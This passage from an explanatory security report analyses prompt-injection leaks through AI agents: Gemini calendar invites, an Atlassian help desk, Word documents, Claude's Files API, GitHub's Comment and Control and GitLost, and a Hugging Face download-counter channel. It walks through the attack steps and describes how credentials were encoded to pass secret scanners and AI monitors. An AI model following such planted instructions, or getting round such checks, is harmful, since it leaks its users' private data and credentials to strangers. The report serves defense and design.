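A reader-set check requires knowing who can read the destination, and office software often doesn't show this to an agent. An administrator may have decided years ago who can see the details of new calendar events, and a new file inherits its folder's permissions. The agent may see only a tool that accepts a title and some text.

### Private meetings in a new calendar event

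In January 2026 the security firm Miggo reported a leak through Gemini, Google's AI assistant, which can read a user's Google Calendar to answer questions about their schedule. Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026) quotes at length from the report by Liad Eliyahu, Miggo's head of research. The leak went as follows:

1. The attacker sent the user a calendar invitation with instructions for Gemini in it.
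2. The user asked Gemini an everyday question, such as whether they were free on Saturday.
3. Gemini loaded the user's events, including the invitation, and followed the instructions to summarise all the meetings on a particular day, private ones included.
4. Gemini created a new event, put the summary in its description and told the user that the time was free.
5. The attacker opened the new event and read the summary.

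The last step depends on the company's settings. Eliyahu wrote that the attacker could see the new event "in many enterprise calendar configurations". SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* leaves out this condition and reports that the attacker had access. The condition matters because companies commonly let colleagues see each other's event details and show outsiders much less. The attack therefore seems most useful to a colleague, or to someone at a partner company with shared calendars. A stranger would probably have needed an invitation to the new event.

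Those colleagues couldn't read the private meetings directly. But the privacy setting applied only to the original events, so it no longer protected the text once Gemini copied it into a new event that more people could see. A reader-set check would have blocked the write.

The attack leaked data only after the user asked Gemini about their schedule, so Miggo somewhat overstated it by promising a leak "without the user lifting a finger" in *Don’t Accept This Invite! How We Weaponized Google Calendar to Break Gemini*, a notice for a webinar about the attack. This is a small obstacle, since people use a calendar assistant to ask about their schedule.

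Google confirmed the flaw and mitigated it. Neither news account describes the change, so it is unclear whether Google restricted who can see the events Gemini creates or only made Gemini better at ignoring planted instructions. Restricting who can see the events would also protect a user whose assistant copies private details by mistake.

### A help-desk ticket with two audiences

Seven months earlier, *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025), from the network security company Cato Networks, had demonstrated a similar leak through a help desk. The researchers used Jira Service Management, in which customers file tickets and a company's staff answer them. Its maker, Atlassian, had recently released an MCP server for it.

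An outsider filed a ticket containing instructions. A support engineer processed the ticket with Claude Sonnet, connected through Atlassian's server. Claude read internal data and wrote it into the ticket. Customers can read their own tickets, so the outsider could read the data.

The data in the Supabase leak also ended up in a support ticket, but that agent had a role that bypassed row-level security, while the agent in the Atlassian case needed only the engineer's ordinary permissions. Support staff have to read internal records and reply to customers, so an agent with their permissions can do both. The outsider never connected to the MCP server. With a simple web search, Waizel and colleagues found many companies with service portals that attackers could target in the same way.

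Cato recommends a rule that blocks MCP calls that create, add or edit things, or at least raises an alert, and it sells a product that can enforce such a rule. Blocking these calls would have kept the data out of the ticket, but it would also remove much of the reason to connect the server. Willison (2025), who saw the attack as another example of the lethal trifecta, quotes Atlassian's description of the server, which advertises creating issues and pages as well as summarising work.

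Atlassian warns customers that AI models are "highly susceptible to unexpected instructions" and that letting agents act for people through MCP carries inherent risks. Waizel and colleagues mention no fix by Atlassian and present the problem as a pattern that any vendor's product could have.

### Word documents that carry instructions onward

The building firm's leak is a made-up example, and the closest published attack on shared documents seems to be one that alters their contents instead of stealing them. Håkon Måløy's post *Context Collapse, Part 3* (En Klype Salt, 2026) describes an attack on Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, in Word. An employee asks Copilot to use an outside document as a source for a financial report, not knowing that the document contains hidden instructions. Copilot changes figures in the report and copies the instructions into it. When a colleague uses that report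 as a source for another, Copilot does the same to the new one, even if nobody still has the original document.

Måløy reported the attack to Microsoft in March 2026. Microsoft released a first mitigation on 3 April, and six days later Måløy confirmed that his original wording no longer worked but a new version did. On 14 July Microsoft upgraded the underlying model to GPT-5.5. The next day Måløy reproduced the attack with GPT-5.6. There was still no robust fix when he published his post two weeks later.

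For this to leak data, Copilot would also have to add private information to a document, and somebody would have to share that document with the attacker. Måløy's scenario includes neither step, but both are plausible, since people write many reports to send to others.

Måløy advises people to treat documents from outside as untrusted and to review what Copilot writes before sharing it. The first precaution is less useful when the instructions spread from one document to the next, because the second victim receives them in a report from a colleague. A filter that trusts text because of who wrote it, as GitHub's lockdown mode does, would therefore let the instructions through.

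### Uploads to the attacker's account

Gemini and the support engineer's agent wrote data into the victim's calendar or help desk, where the victim's company controls who can read it. In October 2025, Johann Rehberger showed in *Claude Pirate*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, that an agent could instead upload data to the attacker's account.

Claude can run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can reach. SecurityWeek reported that the sandbox had network access by default on certain plans. Under the default setting, "Package managers only", the list of approved domains included Anthropic's API as well as sites for downloading software. Other programs use the company's services through this API, which includes a Files API for storing files.

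In Rehberger's demonstration, the user asked Claude to summarise a document that contained planted instructions. Claude looked up the user's most recent conversation, saved it as a file in the sandbox and uploaded it to Anthropic's Files API. The planted instructions supplied the attacker's API key, which works like a password and identifies the account making the request, so the file appeared in the attacker's account. A single upload could be up to 30 megabytes, far larger than most bids, contracts and conversations.

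The attack worked on Rehberger's first attempt, but Claude then refused the instructions for a long time, and the key seemed especially likely to trigger a refusal. He eventually found a version that worked reliably and chose not to publish it.

He reported the problem on 25 October, and Anthropic closed the report within an hour as a model safety issue outside the scope of its security programme. Five days later, Anthropic confirmed that such leaks are in scope and blamed the closure on a "process hiccup". Its documentation already warned that Claude could leak data this way and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it did something unexpected. In January 2026 PromptArmor found that the flaw, which Anthropic had acknowledged but not fixed, also affected Claude Cowork, released two days before. This was the Cowork attack that got around the list of permitted domains.

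The victim's sharing settings can't prevent this, because the victim hasn't shared a file with anyone and the uploaded copy belongs to another customer. A user who finds a strange calendar event can delete it or change who sees it, but can't do either with a file in the attacker's account.

### Binding uploads to the user's account

Rehberger suggests that the sandbox should let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. A list of allowed domains can't enforce this, because requests to the user's account and the attacker's go to the same address and differ only in the key they include. Encryption hides that key from a firewall that checks only addresses.

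One defense is to have a program outside the sandbox make every upload. Claude would give this program the file, and the program would attach the user's own key and discard any other key. Planted instructions could still cause an upload, but the file would arrive in the user's account, where the attacker can't open it.

Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy would not have helped here, because the attacker gave Claude a valid token for the destination, and Claude could use it to send somebody else's data there.

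The same restriction would have to cover every approved service that accepts uploads. Rehberger thinks other domains on Anthropic's list may allow similar attacks, and the list includes GitHub, where anyone can have an account. Binding the agent to the user's account isn't enough on GitHub, because the agent can post publicly from that account, as Claude did in the Pacman repository.

Vendors also have to separate accounts inside services that users never see. In September 2026, Check Point Research disclosed a channel between different customers' ChatGPT sessions. ChatGPT ran each customer's code in its own container. Different customers' containers couldn't contact each other, but they could all fetch software through the same internal service. Code in one container could attach data to an item in that service, and code in another could read it, as TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let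 strangers read Gmail messages* explains. The researchers used this to move a victim's Gmail data to an attacker's session. OpenAI has since shut down the service, according to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session*.

### Which settings stop which leak

The table compares the main controls on three of these leaks. It assumes that the model follows the planted instructions.

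| Control | Calendar event | Help-desk ticket | Upload to the attacker's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on sharing outside the company | Stops outsiders but not colleagues | No effect, because the customer has to read the ticket | No effect |
| New events private, new comments internal | Stops it if the agent can't change the setting or invite guests | Stops it if the agent can't post replies | No effect |
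| Drafts that a person releases | Stops it if the person notices | Stops it if the person notices | Helps only if it covers uploads made by the agent's code |
| Uploads bound to the user's account | No effect | No effect | Stops it |

An administrator can easily limit external sharing, but most companies need exceptions. The building firm has to share its site notes with Leo, the electrical contractor, so it would exempt the folder that the bid leaked through. The limit is more useful for other folders. If the assistant saves the bid in one of them, outsiders can't open it there, even if somebody tries to share it.

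Private defaults protect data when an agent doesn't check who can read what it writes, which is probably true of most agents most of the time. They are weaker against planted instructions if the agent can choose the visibility itself. An attacker could tell the agent to create a public event, or a private one with the attacker as a guest, since guests can read the description. A developer could therefore leave visibility and guests out of a calendar assistant's tool for creating events and have the user set them by hand.

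Help desks separate readers more cleanly because they commonly distinguish internal notes, which only staff can read, from replies to the customer. If the support engineer's agent can write only notes and can't turn a note into a reply, it can still summarise a case and propose an answer, but planted instructions can't make it send anything to the customer. Drafting the reply still carries a risk, because an agent that works from the whole ticket also reads the internal notes and may repeat them.

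In a staged write, the agent drafts a change and a person or a separate program carries it out. The draft must be stored where an attacker can't read it. In Google Docs, other editors can see a suggested edit before anyone accepts it, so an attacker with edit access could immediately read any private data it contains. A pull request in a public repository has the same problem. A private draft avoids it, but the protection then depends on how closely people read what they approve.

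A draft-only agent must also be unable to get another agent to publish for it. A researcher at the security firm AppOmni showed how this safeguard can fail in ServiceNow, a platform companies use for help desks and other internal services. The researcher had a seemingly harmless agent get more powerful ones to read and change records and email the contents of other records outside the company. AppOmni recommends supervising the agents' actions and keeping agents with different duties apart.

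### Folders that gain readers later

Even a write to the right place can become a leak if the folder is shared later. Suppose Nadia's assistant saves a summary of the bid in a folder called Pricing, which only she and Owen can open. Both may read the bid, so a reader-set check correctly allows the write. Pricing is inside a folder called School, which also holds the electrical drawings. Three weeks later, Leo asks for the drawings, and Nadia shares School with him. The summary inherits the folder's permissions, so Leo can now open it, even though the assistant isn't running and nobody has edited the file.

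If $y$ is the summary, $d$ is the place where the assistant saves it and $t_0$ is the time of the write, the check establishes that

$$R_{t_0}(d) \subseteq R(y)$$

where $R_t(d)$ is everyone who can read $d$ at time $t$. Keeping the bid private requires

$$R_t(d) \subseteq R(y) \quad \text{for every } t \geq t_0$$

Nadia's decision to share the folder breaks this second condition. Moving the summary into the site folder or adding Leo to a chat group that already has access would also break it. Calendar events and tickets can gain readers in similar ways. A new guest can read an event description written before they were invited, and a customer who joins an existing ticket can usually read the earlier replies.

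Deleting the price before sharing the file may not help either. Google Docs keeps earlier versions of a document, and anyone with editing rights can normally view them. If the assistant put the price in a draft, and Nadia removed it and then gave Leo editing rights, he could open the earlier version and see it. If she copied the finished text into a new document and shared that instead, it wouldn't include the earlier versions.

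The most direct solution is to repeat the check whenever someone changes who can read a file. The platform would have to store the summary's label with the file, then warn Nadia that School contains something based on a spreadsheet Leo can't open. Without that warning, the firm can keep the assistant's working files in a folder that nobody shares and have Nadia copy out what others need. This takes more work than saving the summary beside the site notes, where she originally wanted it, but it makes her choose the readers when she knows who they are.

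## Coding agents that comment on GitHub, late 2025 to November 2026

Nadia is there when her assistant writes a draft, so she can look it over before she shares it. Developers run many coding agents unattended in a build pipeline, which is automation that starts when something happens in a code repository, such as a new issue or a proposed change. GitHub's version is GitHub Actions, and each set of automated jobs in it is called a workflow.

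### Why agents in build pipelines are exposed

A traditional workflow follows fixed steps, such as running tests or publishing a release, while an agent in the same position reads what people have written and decides what to do next. In June 2026 Microsoft published an analysis of why this is risky in Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs Claude inside a workflow. The workflow executes on a runner, usually a temporary virtual machine. Depending on the settings, the runner may hold a repository token, cloud credentials, tokens for publishing packages and keys to outside services. In a public repository, anyone can write the issues and pull requests that the agent reads, and anyone can read the comments it often posts in response.

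In the Pacman case, the attacker had to wait for the owner to ask about the open issues. In a pipeline, opening an issue can start the agent. If the repository is public, the attacker can also plan ahead by reading the file in it that lists the agent's tools.

### Comment and Control

On 15 April 2026 Aonan Guan, a security engineer, published an attack on three such agents that he had developed with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. He called it "Comment and Control" (SecurityWeek, *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*), a pun on command and control, the security term for the server an intruder uses to direct hijacked machines. Guan needed no such server because GitHub delivered his instructions to the agents and the credentials back to him (Techzine, *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*).

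| Product | Text the agent read | Credential exposed | Where the agent wrote it | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | Title of a pull request | Credentials available to the workflow | Its security report or the Actions log | Paid a bounty |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | Title and text of an issue | Gemini API key | A public issue | Paid a bounty of $1,337 |
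| Copilot Agent (GitHub) | Text of an issue | Credentials in the agent's environment | A commit pushed to a pull request | Paid a bounty |

The details of the Claude attack come from Digital Today, and those of the Gemini attack from Guan's own post, which ThreatCluster reprinted. VPN Central's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot* lists commits among the places where the stolen credentials appeared. According to Claw Times, which cites The Register, none of the three companies published a security advisory or requested a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. Many security teams use CVEs to decide what to update, so a team running an old version of one of these tools might not have known to update it.

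The Copilot result is the most informative because GitHub had added the most protection. All three products relied on the model's own caution and on warnings in its prompt. GitHub also filtered credentials out of the agent's environment, scanned its output for secrets and put the agent behind a network firewall. Guan reports that he got past all three of these added defenses. The firewall was unlikely to help because a coding agent has to reach GitHub to do its job.

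The Copilot agent on GitHub now pushes its work to a separate branch or to a pull request that someone has asked it to work on, and a person must review the agent's draft pull requests before merging them. These rules protect the code, but the review comes too late to keep a secret in a public repository, as in the Pacman leak of 2025.

### Why secret scanning misses some secrets

Secret scanning searches text for strings that look like passwords, keys or tokens. GitHub added it to its MCP server to stop roughly this kind of attack, in which text in a public issue tricks an agent into pasting a credential into a tool call. The scan is on by default for public repositories, and GitHub says it covers the agent's responses as well as its actions. When the scan blocks a call, most users get a link to proceed anyway. The link is useful after a false alarm, but a user who clicks it without checking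 could release a real key.

Both Guan and Microsoft got a credential past GitHub's scanning by having the agent write it in an altered form.

In Microsoft's test, the agent got the credential through its file-reading tool. As a precaution, Anthropic had Claude run its commands in a sandbox without credentials in workflows that outsiders could trigger. But the file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox, in the main process, which still had the Anthropic API key in its environment. A planted instruction could make Claude read the key and write it in an issue comment or, under some settings, in the log. Microsoft reported this on 29 April 2026. Six days later, Anthropic released a version that stops the tool from opening the system files that exposed the key.

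Microsoft first had an AI model probe the running system for an hour, but the model did not find the flaw. The researchers found it after they gave the model the source code and directed its work themselves.

Blocking those files fixes one route to the key. It doesn't help the scanner, whose weakness is more general. A scanner can look for patterns, because many services issue keys with a fixed prefix and length, or it can look for the exact values of secrets it already knows. In both cases it recognises particular strings, while the attacker only needs something from which to work the key out. Let $s$ be the key, $f$ any change that the attacker can reverse, and $D$ the set of texts that the scanner blocks. The key gets through whenever

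$$f(s) \notin D$$

Common encodings are worth adding to $D$ because this stops careless attackers as well as accidents. But a key can be reversibly changed in endless ways, many of which make it look like any other random string. GitHub is full of harmless random-looking strings, such as 40-character commit identifiers, so a scanner can't simply block them all. Even if it did, it would miss a key the agent had spelled out in ordinary words.

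Counting the possible comments gives a firmer limit. If a filter leaves the agent a choice of $N$ different comments, each comment can carry up to $\log_2 N$ bits, whatever the filter looks for. A key made of 40 random digits and upper- or lower-case letters holds about 238 bits. If an agent that sorts incoming issues may post only one of eight fixed replies, each reply carries at most three bits. Leaking the key would then take at least 80 comments, and somebody would probably notice. A single free-text comment can carry the whole key because it has so many possible wordings.

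Content filters therefore work well for an agent that needs to write very little, but an agent that writes freely is safer if it never has access to the key.

### GitHub's design of March 2026

GitHub Agentic Workflows, released in early 2026, takes this approach. A team describes a job in plain language in a Markdown file, and a compiler turns the file into a workflow with fixed permissions. GitHub's *Under the hood*, published in March, describes the design. GitHub assumes that the agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't and will misuse legitimate channels, for example by encoding secrets in public issues, pull requests and comments.

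A run goes as follows:

1. The agent starts in a container, an isolated environment, with no credentials in it. Other containers hold the key for the language model and the token for GitHub, and pass the agent's requests on.
2. The agent reads from GitHub through an MCP server that can't write.
3. When the agent wants to post or change something, it sends a request to a second server, which only stores it. GitHub calls these requests safe outputs.
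4. After the agent has finished, software checks the type and number of the requests and then their content.
5. A separate job, which has permission to write, carries out the requests that pass.

These are staged writes. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft from October, also separates the agent that reads from the job that writes.

Keeping secrets out of the container was awkward, because coding agents need compilers and other programs from the host machine. GitHub gives the agent a read-only view of the host's files and covers selected locations with empty folders. It also sends all the agent's web traffic through a firewall with a list of permitted domains. If the three products in Guan's attack had worked this way, their agents would have had no keys to post. However, GitHub's *Security Architecture* warns that the container holding the model key doesn't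 check which program in the agent's container is calling it. Malicious code could therefore use the key to run up a bill, but couldn't steal it.

The workflow's author lists the types of change the agent may request, and each type has a maximum number per run. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the default is one comment, one new issue and one pull request, although an agent that reviews code may leave ten comments on particular lines. If the author lists no types, the agent can still open one issue unless the author turns that off. In a public repository, a workflow that seems to write nothing can therefore still post text that anyone can read.

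These limits were designed mainly to prevent nuisances, such as an agent flooding a repository with pointless issues. They do little to prevent leaks, because a single issue can hold 65,000 characters. They would slow leaks from the agent with eight fixed replies, which would need 80 runs to leak its key at one comment per run.

One of the content checks removes web addresses outside the permitted domains, which closes the image-link route of 2023. Another searches the agent's files for the exact values of the secrets that the workflow uses and masks all but the first three characters. Exact matching catches passwords with no recognisable format, which pattern matching would miss, but both methods can miss a secret that has been altered. Exact matching also misses a password that someone left in a private repository and never listed in the workflow.

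A second AI model then checks the requests for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, the whole workflow stops if the model finds any of these or if the check breaks down. The model can't write anything, and it sees the stored requests instead of the live repository. By default it uses the same AI engine as the agent, with a different prompt, so text that fools the agent may well fool the check too. The workflow's author can choose a different engine, add instructions or turn the check off.

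None of these five steps requires a person's approval. GitHub notes that permitted requests may publish content automatically, and that any review depends on the workflow's settings. This makes the design useful for overnight work, but it also means that the checks have to detect leaks without human help.

GitHub also doesn't try to stop attacks that use covert channels or side channels, such as the download counter in a leak that Novee reported in 2026. A comment is an overt channel in Kemmerer's sense, so the design is meant to stop leaks through comments.

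### GitLost

Microsoft, which owns GitHub, recommended the design in its June analysis as a way to keep secrets from leaking. On 6 July 2026 Noma Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents, disclosed a leak that got through it. Levi, in *GitLost*, describes a workflow that started whenever an issue was assigned to someone, read the issue's title and text, and replied with a comment. The workflow also had read access to the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. The leak went as follows:

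1. The attacker opened an issue in a public repository. It looked like a request from a vice president of sales who had just met a customer.
2. An automation assigned the issue, which started the workflow.
3. The agent followed the instructions in the issue and fetched the README files of two repositories, one public and one private.
4. The agent asked to post a comment containing both files, and the comment appeared on the public issue.
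5. Anyone could read it.

A small change of wording got around GitHub's guardrails, which were meant to make the model refuse. Noma published the record of the run, so others can check what happened, but one successful run doesn't show how often the attack works.

Most of the design did its job, as the table shows.

| Layer | What happened in GitLost | Worked as designed? |
|---|---|---|
| No secrets in the container | The agent leaked a README and no credentials | Yes |
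| Read-only access | The agent couldn't post anything directly | Yes |
| Staged write | The agent requested the comment through the permitted tool | Yes |
| Limits on type and number | The workflow allowed comments, and the agent asked for one | Yes |
| Network firewall | The agent had no need to contact an outside server | Yes, but it made no difference |
| Secret masking | A README is ordinary text, with no listed secret to find | Yes, but it made no difference |
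| Second AI model | The comment appeared anyway | No, unless someone had turned it off |
| Filter on authors | The agent read the planted issue | No, unless it didn't apply |

Read-only access did not prevent the leak, because the agent could still read a README and request a comment.

The comment was allowed because each check examined one thing at a time. The workflow's author had permitted comments on issues, and this one contained no key, suspicious link or code. It was a leak because it copied text from a private repository to a public page, and none of the limits compared the text's source with its destination. The second model might have flagged it, since it looks for signs of prompt injection, but private text in a public place isn't one of the three threats it reports on. An author who wanted that check would have to add it.

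### The comparison GitHub had built but not switched on

GitHub already had most of the tools needed to compare them. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes an information-flow system for Agentic Workflows that, like FIDES, uses separate labels for secrecy and integrity, which it applies to both agents and data. A secrecy label is a set of tags for private repositories.

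Let $S(a)$ be the agent's secrecy label and $S(d)$ the destination's. The agent may write to the destination only if

$$S(a) \subseteq S(d)$$

In GitLost, the agent had read the private repository `testlocal`, so its label would have contained that repository's tag. A public issue has an empty secrecy label. Since

$$\{\texttt{testlocal}\} \not\subseteq \varnothing$$

the rule would have refused the comment, however politely the attacker had worded the issue. This is the star-property with repositories in place of categories. It gives the same answer as a reader-set check, because everyone can read a public issue and only some people can read `testlocal`.

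But GitHub enforced only the integrity half. In a post that was online by June, GitHub Next acknowledged that the system labels private data but does not yet stop it from reaching the wrong place, and that the filter "cannot prevent leaks across repos". GitHub had therefore described the gap in general terms before Noma publicly demonstrated it.

With the rule switched on as GitHub Next states it, an agent would already have to carry a repository's tag before it could read from that repository. An agent with access to every private repository in a company would therefore start each run with all their tags and could never comment in public, even to answer a question from a public file. The secure computers of the 1970s had the same problem when they fixed a program's level in advance. If the system instead added each tag when the agent first read from that repository, only the runs that had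 opened something private would lose the right to comment in public. A triage agent rarely needs to read private material and comment in public in the same run, so this would probably inconvenience most teams very little.

### GitHub's response

In July, The Next Web's *GitLost* reported that there was no code fix for the vulnerability and that Noma had proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories. GitHub hadn't added the note by then or replied to The Register. It later updated its documentation to describe the vulnerable configuration, according to Forkast, but has issued no CVE, advisory or public statement.

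GitHub's current rules for Agentic Workflows can still prevent the same leak, depending on how a team uses them.

**Repository visibility.** By default, the agent can read the repository it works in and any public repository. To read other private repositories, it needs a personal access token with access to them, according to GitHub's FAQ. This leak can't happen if the team never supplies such a token. Teams that do should also fill in the setting that lists the permitted repositories, because GitHub says it defaults to "all", which leaves the token's access as the only limit.

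These settings control what the agent reads. In March GitHub promised further rules "in the coming months" that would depend on whether a repository is public or private. A pull request in the Agentic Workflows project describes a setting called `private-to-public-flows`, which would let an author allow all such flows or list exceptions. Strict mode, the normal mode, would reject the general permission. This suggests that GitHub intends to block private-to-public writes by default, but the pull request alone doesn't establish that the block is in force.

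**Author trust.** The integrity filter sorts content into levels, according to who wrote it and whether a maintainer has accepted it.

| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the main branch |
| Approved | Content from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
| Unapproved | Content from contributors, including first-time ones |
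| None | Content from people with no history in the project |
| Blocked | Content from users the team has blocked |

In a public repository, the agent sees only the top two levels unless the author lowers the threshold. A maintainer can approve a single issue by adding a label or, if the team has set this up, a thumbs-up. A thumbs-down overrides the approval. A private repository has no threshold by default, so everything counts as approved. This is reasonable when only staff write there. But if a company has a web form that files customers' bug reports as issues in a private repository, a stranger's text also counts as approved, because the filter checks where the text is and not who first typed it.

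The default threshold also interferes with these agents' most popular job, sorting issues filed by the public. GitHub's *Example* recommends that public projects begin with a triage agent that reads everything, including text from untrusted users, and responds publicly with labels and comments. Such an agent is safe from this leak if it can read only the public repository, because it then has no private data to reveal.

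**Lockdown mode**, GitHub's older filter, checks only whether an author can push code. If the agent requests a specific issue written by someone who can't, GitHub returns an error, while some other tools omit outsiders' content from their results. The filter does not affect private repositories, according to the August 2026 wording that Classmethod quotes.

Aikido, a security company, lists an error in how lockdown mode checked permissions, which could let an outsider's text through. The error affected server versions up to 1.0.2, and GitHub fixed it in 1.0.3.

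According to a March 2026 copy of GitHub's *GitHub Tools* page, lockdown mode came on automatically for public repositories when a team used its own token. Noma's workflow could read private repositories, so it presumably had such a token, and one might expect lockdown mode to have hidden the planted issue. It didn't, possibly because the workflow had turned the filter off, as a triage workflow would, or because an account with push access had written the issue, since Noma was testing on its own repositories. The workflow may also have put the issue's text directly into the agent's prompt, whereas the newer filter checks what the agent fetches with its tools. GitHub cleans up text placed in the prompt this way, for example by neutralising HTML tags and removing untrusted links, but leaves a polite request in plain English unchanged.

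By default, GitHub also lets only people with write access to the repository start a workflow, according to a copy of its instructions hosted by Libre-Chip. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* adds that pull requests from forks (copies of the repository under other accounts) don't start one either. A workflow's author can exempt chosen bots from the write-access rule. In GitLost, a stranger wrote the issue but an automation assigned it, so the event that started the agent came from inside the organisation. An automation that assigns every new issue is a small example of a confused deputy, because anyone who can open an issue can use the automation's permission to start the workflow.

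### Platform flaw or customer configuration

Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) puts much of the blame on the workflow, which had more permissions than it needed. There is good evidence for this. An agent can't read other private repositories until someone gives it a token for them, and someone also has to allow it to comment on public issues. Noma itself asked only for a warning in the documentation. Kiteworks, in *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, stresses that the agent did only what it was authorised to do.

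Kiteworks also reports Noma's view that the underlying design flaw is still there. Forkast agrees, and takes the lack of a CVE as a sign that GitHub is treating an architectural problem as a configuration problem. GitHub's *Maintaining Repos with Agentic Workflows* gives this view some support. It shows how to let an agent read every repository in an organisation and describes this as useful for teams that work across several, so a team that did this would be unlikely to think it had misconfigured anything. However, the same example keeps out text from strangers, which Noma's workflow let in.

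A narrower token would have prevented GitLost, so the configuration was partly at fault, and a team whose triage agent can read the whole company's code should replace the token today. But a developer who wants to report a bug from private code to a public library needs the agent to have access to both repositories, and no token can let it read the private one while stopping it from repeating the contents in the public one. GitHub allows her to add her own check on the agent's output, but a script that searches for copied text would fail as soon as the agent paraphrased it. GitHub is much better placed than its customers to compare the repository the agent read with the audience for the issue, because it knows both and controls the job that posts the comment. It had already accepted that it should make this comparison.

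In the meantime, Microsoft advises customers to follow Meta's Rule of Two. It also recommends a separate key for each workflow, so that a stolen key gives access to less and its misuse is easier to trace. For Noma's workflow, the simplest way to follow the rule would be to remove the agent's access to private repositories, since it needs to read strangers' issues and post public comments to do triage.

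### Whether anyone has stolen data this way

There is no confirmed theft by Comment and Control or GitLost. In April 2026, OffSeq's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* listed no known criminal use of Comment and Control. Noma demonstrated GitLost on its own repositories.

People have tried to manipulate agents on GitHub. Microsoft began its research after finding planted instructions in public repositories that used AI workflows from several vendors. One set was in an HTML comment, which a browser doesn't display but the model reads. Another was in an issue on a fork of a large documentation project, disguised as a request for a diagnostic feature. The triage agent there could search files and open pull requests, and it followed the instructions and proposed a change containing hidden code. If someone had merged the change, the code would have stolen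 the login sessions of people visiting the documentation site. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the fork to test which instructions worked.

That attacker wanted to put something into a repository, not get private data out. But an agent outside a researcher's own test setup followed instructions in a stranger's issue and wrote the result in public. To leak data, it would only also have needed access to something private. A private README in a public comment would be conspicuous, and somebody at the company might report it. A credential in an altered form would be much easier to overlook, so the lack of reports is weaker evidence that keys haven't been stolen than that documents haven't.

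## Download counters, file names and other small fields, 2026

Comment and Control and GitLost both put private text where outsiders could read it. In another leak from 2026, the agent sent data out through download counts on Hugging Face, without writing any text. Hugging Face is a site where anyone can publish AI models and see how often people have downloaded them.

### How a download count revealed a secret

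Elad Meged, a founding engineer at Novee Security, tested Claude Code in Anthropic's own repository with the default settings, so Anthropic couldn't blame a customer's configuration, as Expert Insights' *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* notes. Meged found three leaks in about three months, each new one after Anthropic had fixed the last. In the second, Claude read the workflow's credentials and a reporting feature published them in the workflow's summary. Anthropic blocked that route but left Claude able to read the credentials, because it had never intended its limits on reading files as a security barrier.

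Meged found another exit in WebFetch, Claude Code's built-in tool for fetching web pages. WebFetch asks for permission before it contacts an unfamiliar site but skips the question for a list of approved ones, so that an agent can look things up when nobody is there to answer. *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, a set of notes on his talk at the 2026 Black Hat security conference, puts the list at about 98 sites, including documentation, cloud providers and software registries. Claude couldn't upload the secret to these sites, and WebFetch wouldn't follow a redirect from one site to another. But Hugging Face was on the list, and it counts a request for certain files as a download. The leak went as follows:

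1. The attacker set up 64 repositories on Hugging Face, one for each character that could appear in the secret.
2. Planted text had Claude read the secret and fetch a file from the repository that stood for the first character.
3. Hugging Face raised that repository's public download count.
4. The attacker looked at the 64 counts and saw which one had changed.
5. Claude and the attacker repeated this for each remaining character.

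The attacker has to check the download counts after each character. If Claude fetched the files for a whole key before the attacker checked, the counts would show which characters the key contained but not their order.

### When reading changes something

Meged told Help Net Security (*An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*) that this channel had "no outbound connection to an attacker, no writes, no logs". WebFetch only reads, but each fetch changed a number on a public page.

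Permission systems usually classify a tool by what it does to the user's own data, but the risk of a leak depends on whether using the tool changes anything an outsider can see. In its advice on Lockdown Mode, OpenAI rates reading in trusted apps as a lower risk because it has no visible side effect. This is often true, but not on a site that publishes download counts, and it may not be true on a platform that shows a document's owner who has viewed it. An attacker who owned two documents on such a platform could share both with a user and learn one bit from which one the user's agent opened.

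An administrator who checks an agent's tools with Kemmerer's matrix has to mark file fetching with an M, for "modify", in the download count's row, because fetching a file changes the count.

### The official record and its three scores

The flaw, CVE-2026-54316, affects Claude Code from version 0.2.54 until the fix in 2.1.163. According to the advisory text in GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), dated 17 June, users with automatic updates had already received the new version, while others had to install it themselves. Users who had restricted Claude's tools were also exposed, because those restrictions didn't apply to requests to Hugging Face. Neither the advisory nor the official record describes what Anthropic changed.

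MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), lists three types of weakness: an overly permissive list of allowed inputs (here, the approved sites), exposure of sensitive information, and a covert storage channel, which is CWE-515 in MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses. A download count fits the term "covert storage channel" better than a comment would.

Security databases rate the flaw's severity differently. They use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10 and has several versions.

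| Where the score appears | CVSS version | Score | Does a user have to do anything? | Can the attacker alter data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE | 4.0 | 6.0, medium | Only something ordinary | No |
| GitLab | 3.1 | 6.5, medium | Yes | No |
| Watchstack's *Vulnerability Report* | 3.1 | 9.1, critical | No | Yes, seriously |

The first score uses a different formula from the other two, so the gap between 6.0 and 6.5 means little. The gap between 6.5 and 9.1 comes from the answers in the last two columns. A critical score seems too high, because the only data the leak alters is the download count on the attacker's own repositories. But it is reasonable to score the flaw as needing no user action when Claude runs unattended in a build pipeline. Changing only the answer about user action in GitLab's assessment would give 7.5, which CVSS classes as high. A team that runs Claude in a pipeline should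 probably treat the flaw as more urgent than its official score suggests.

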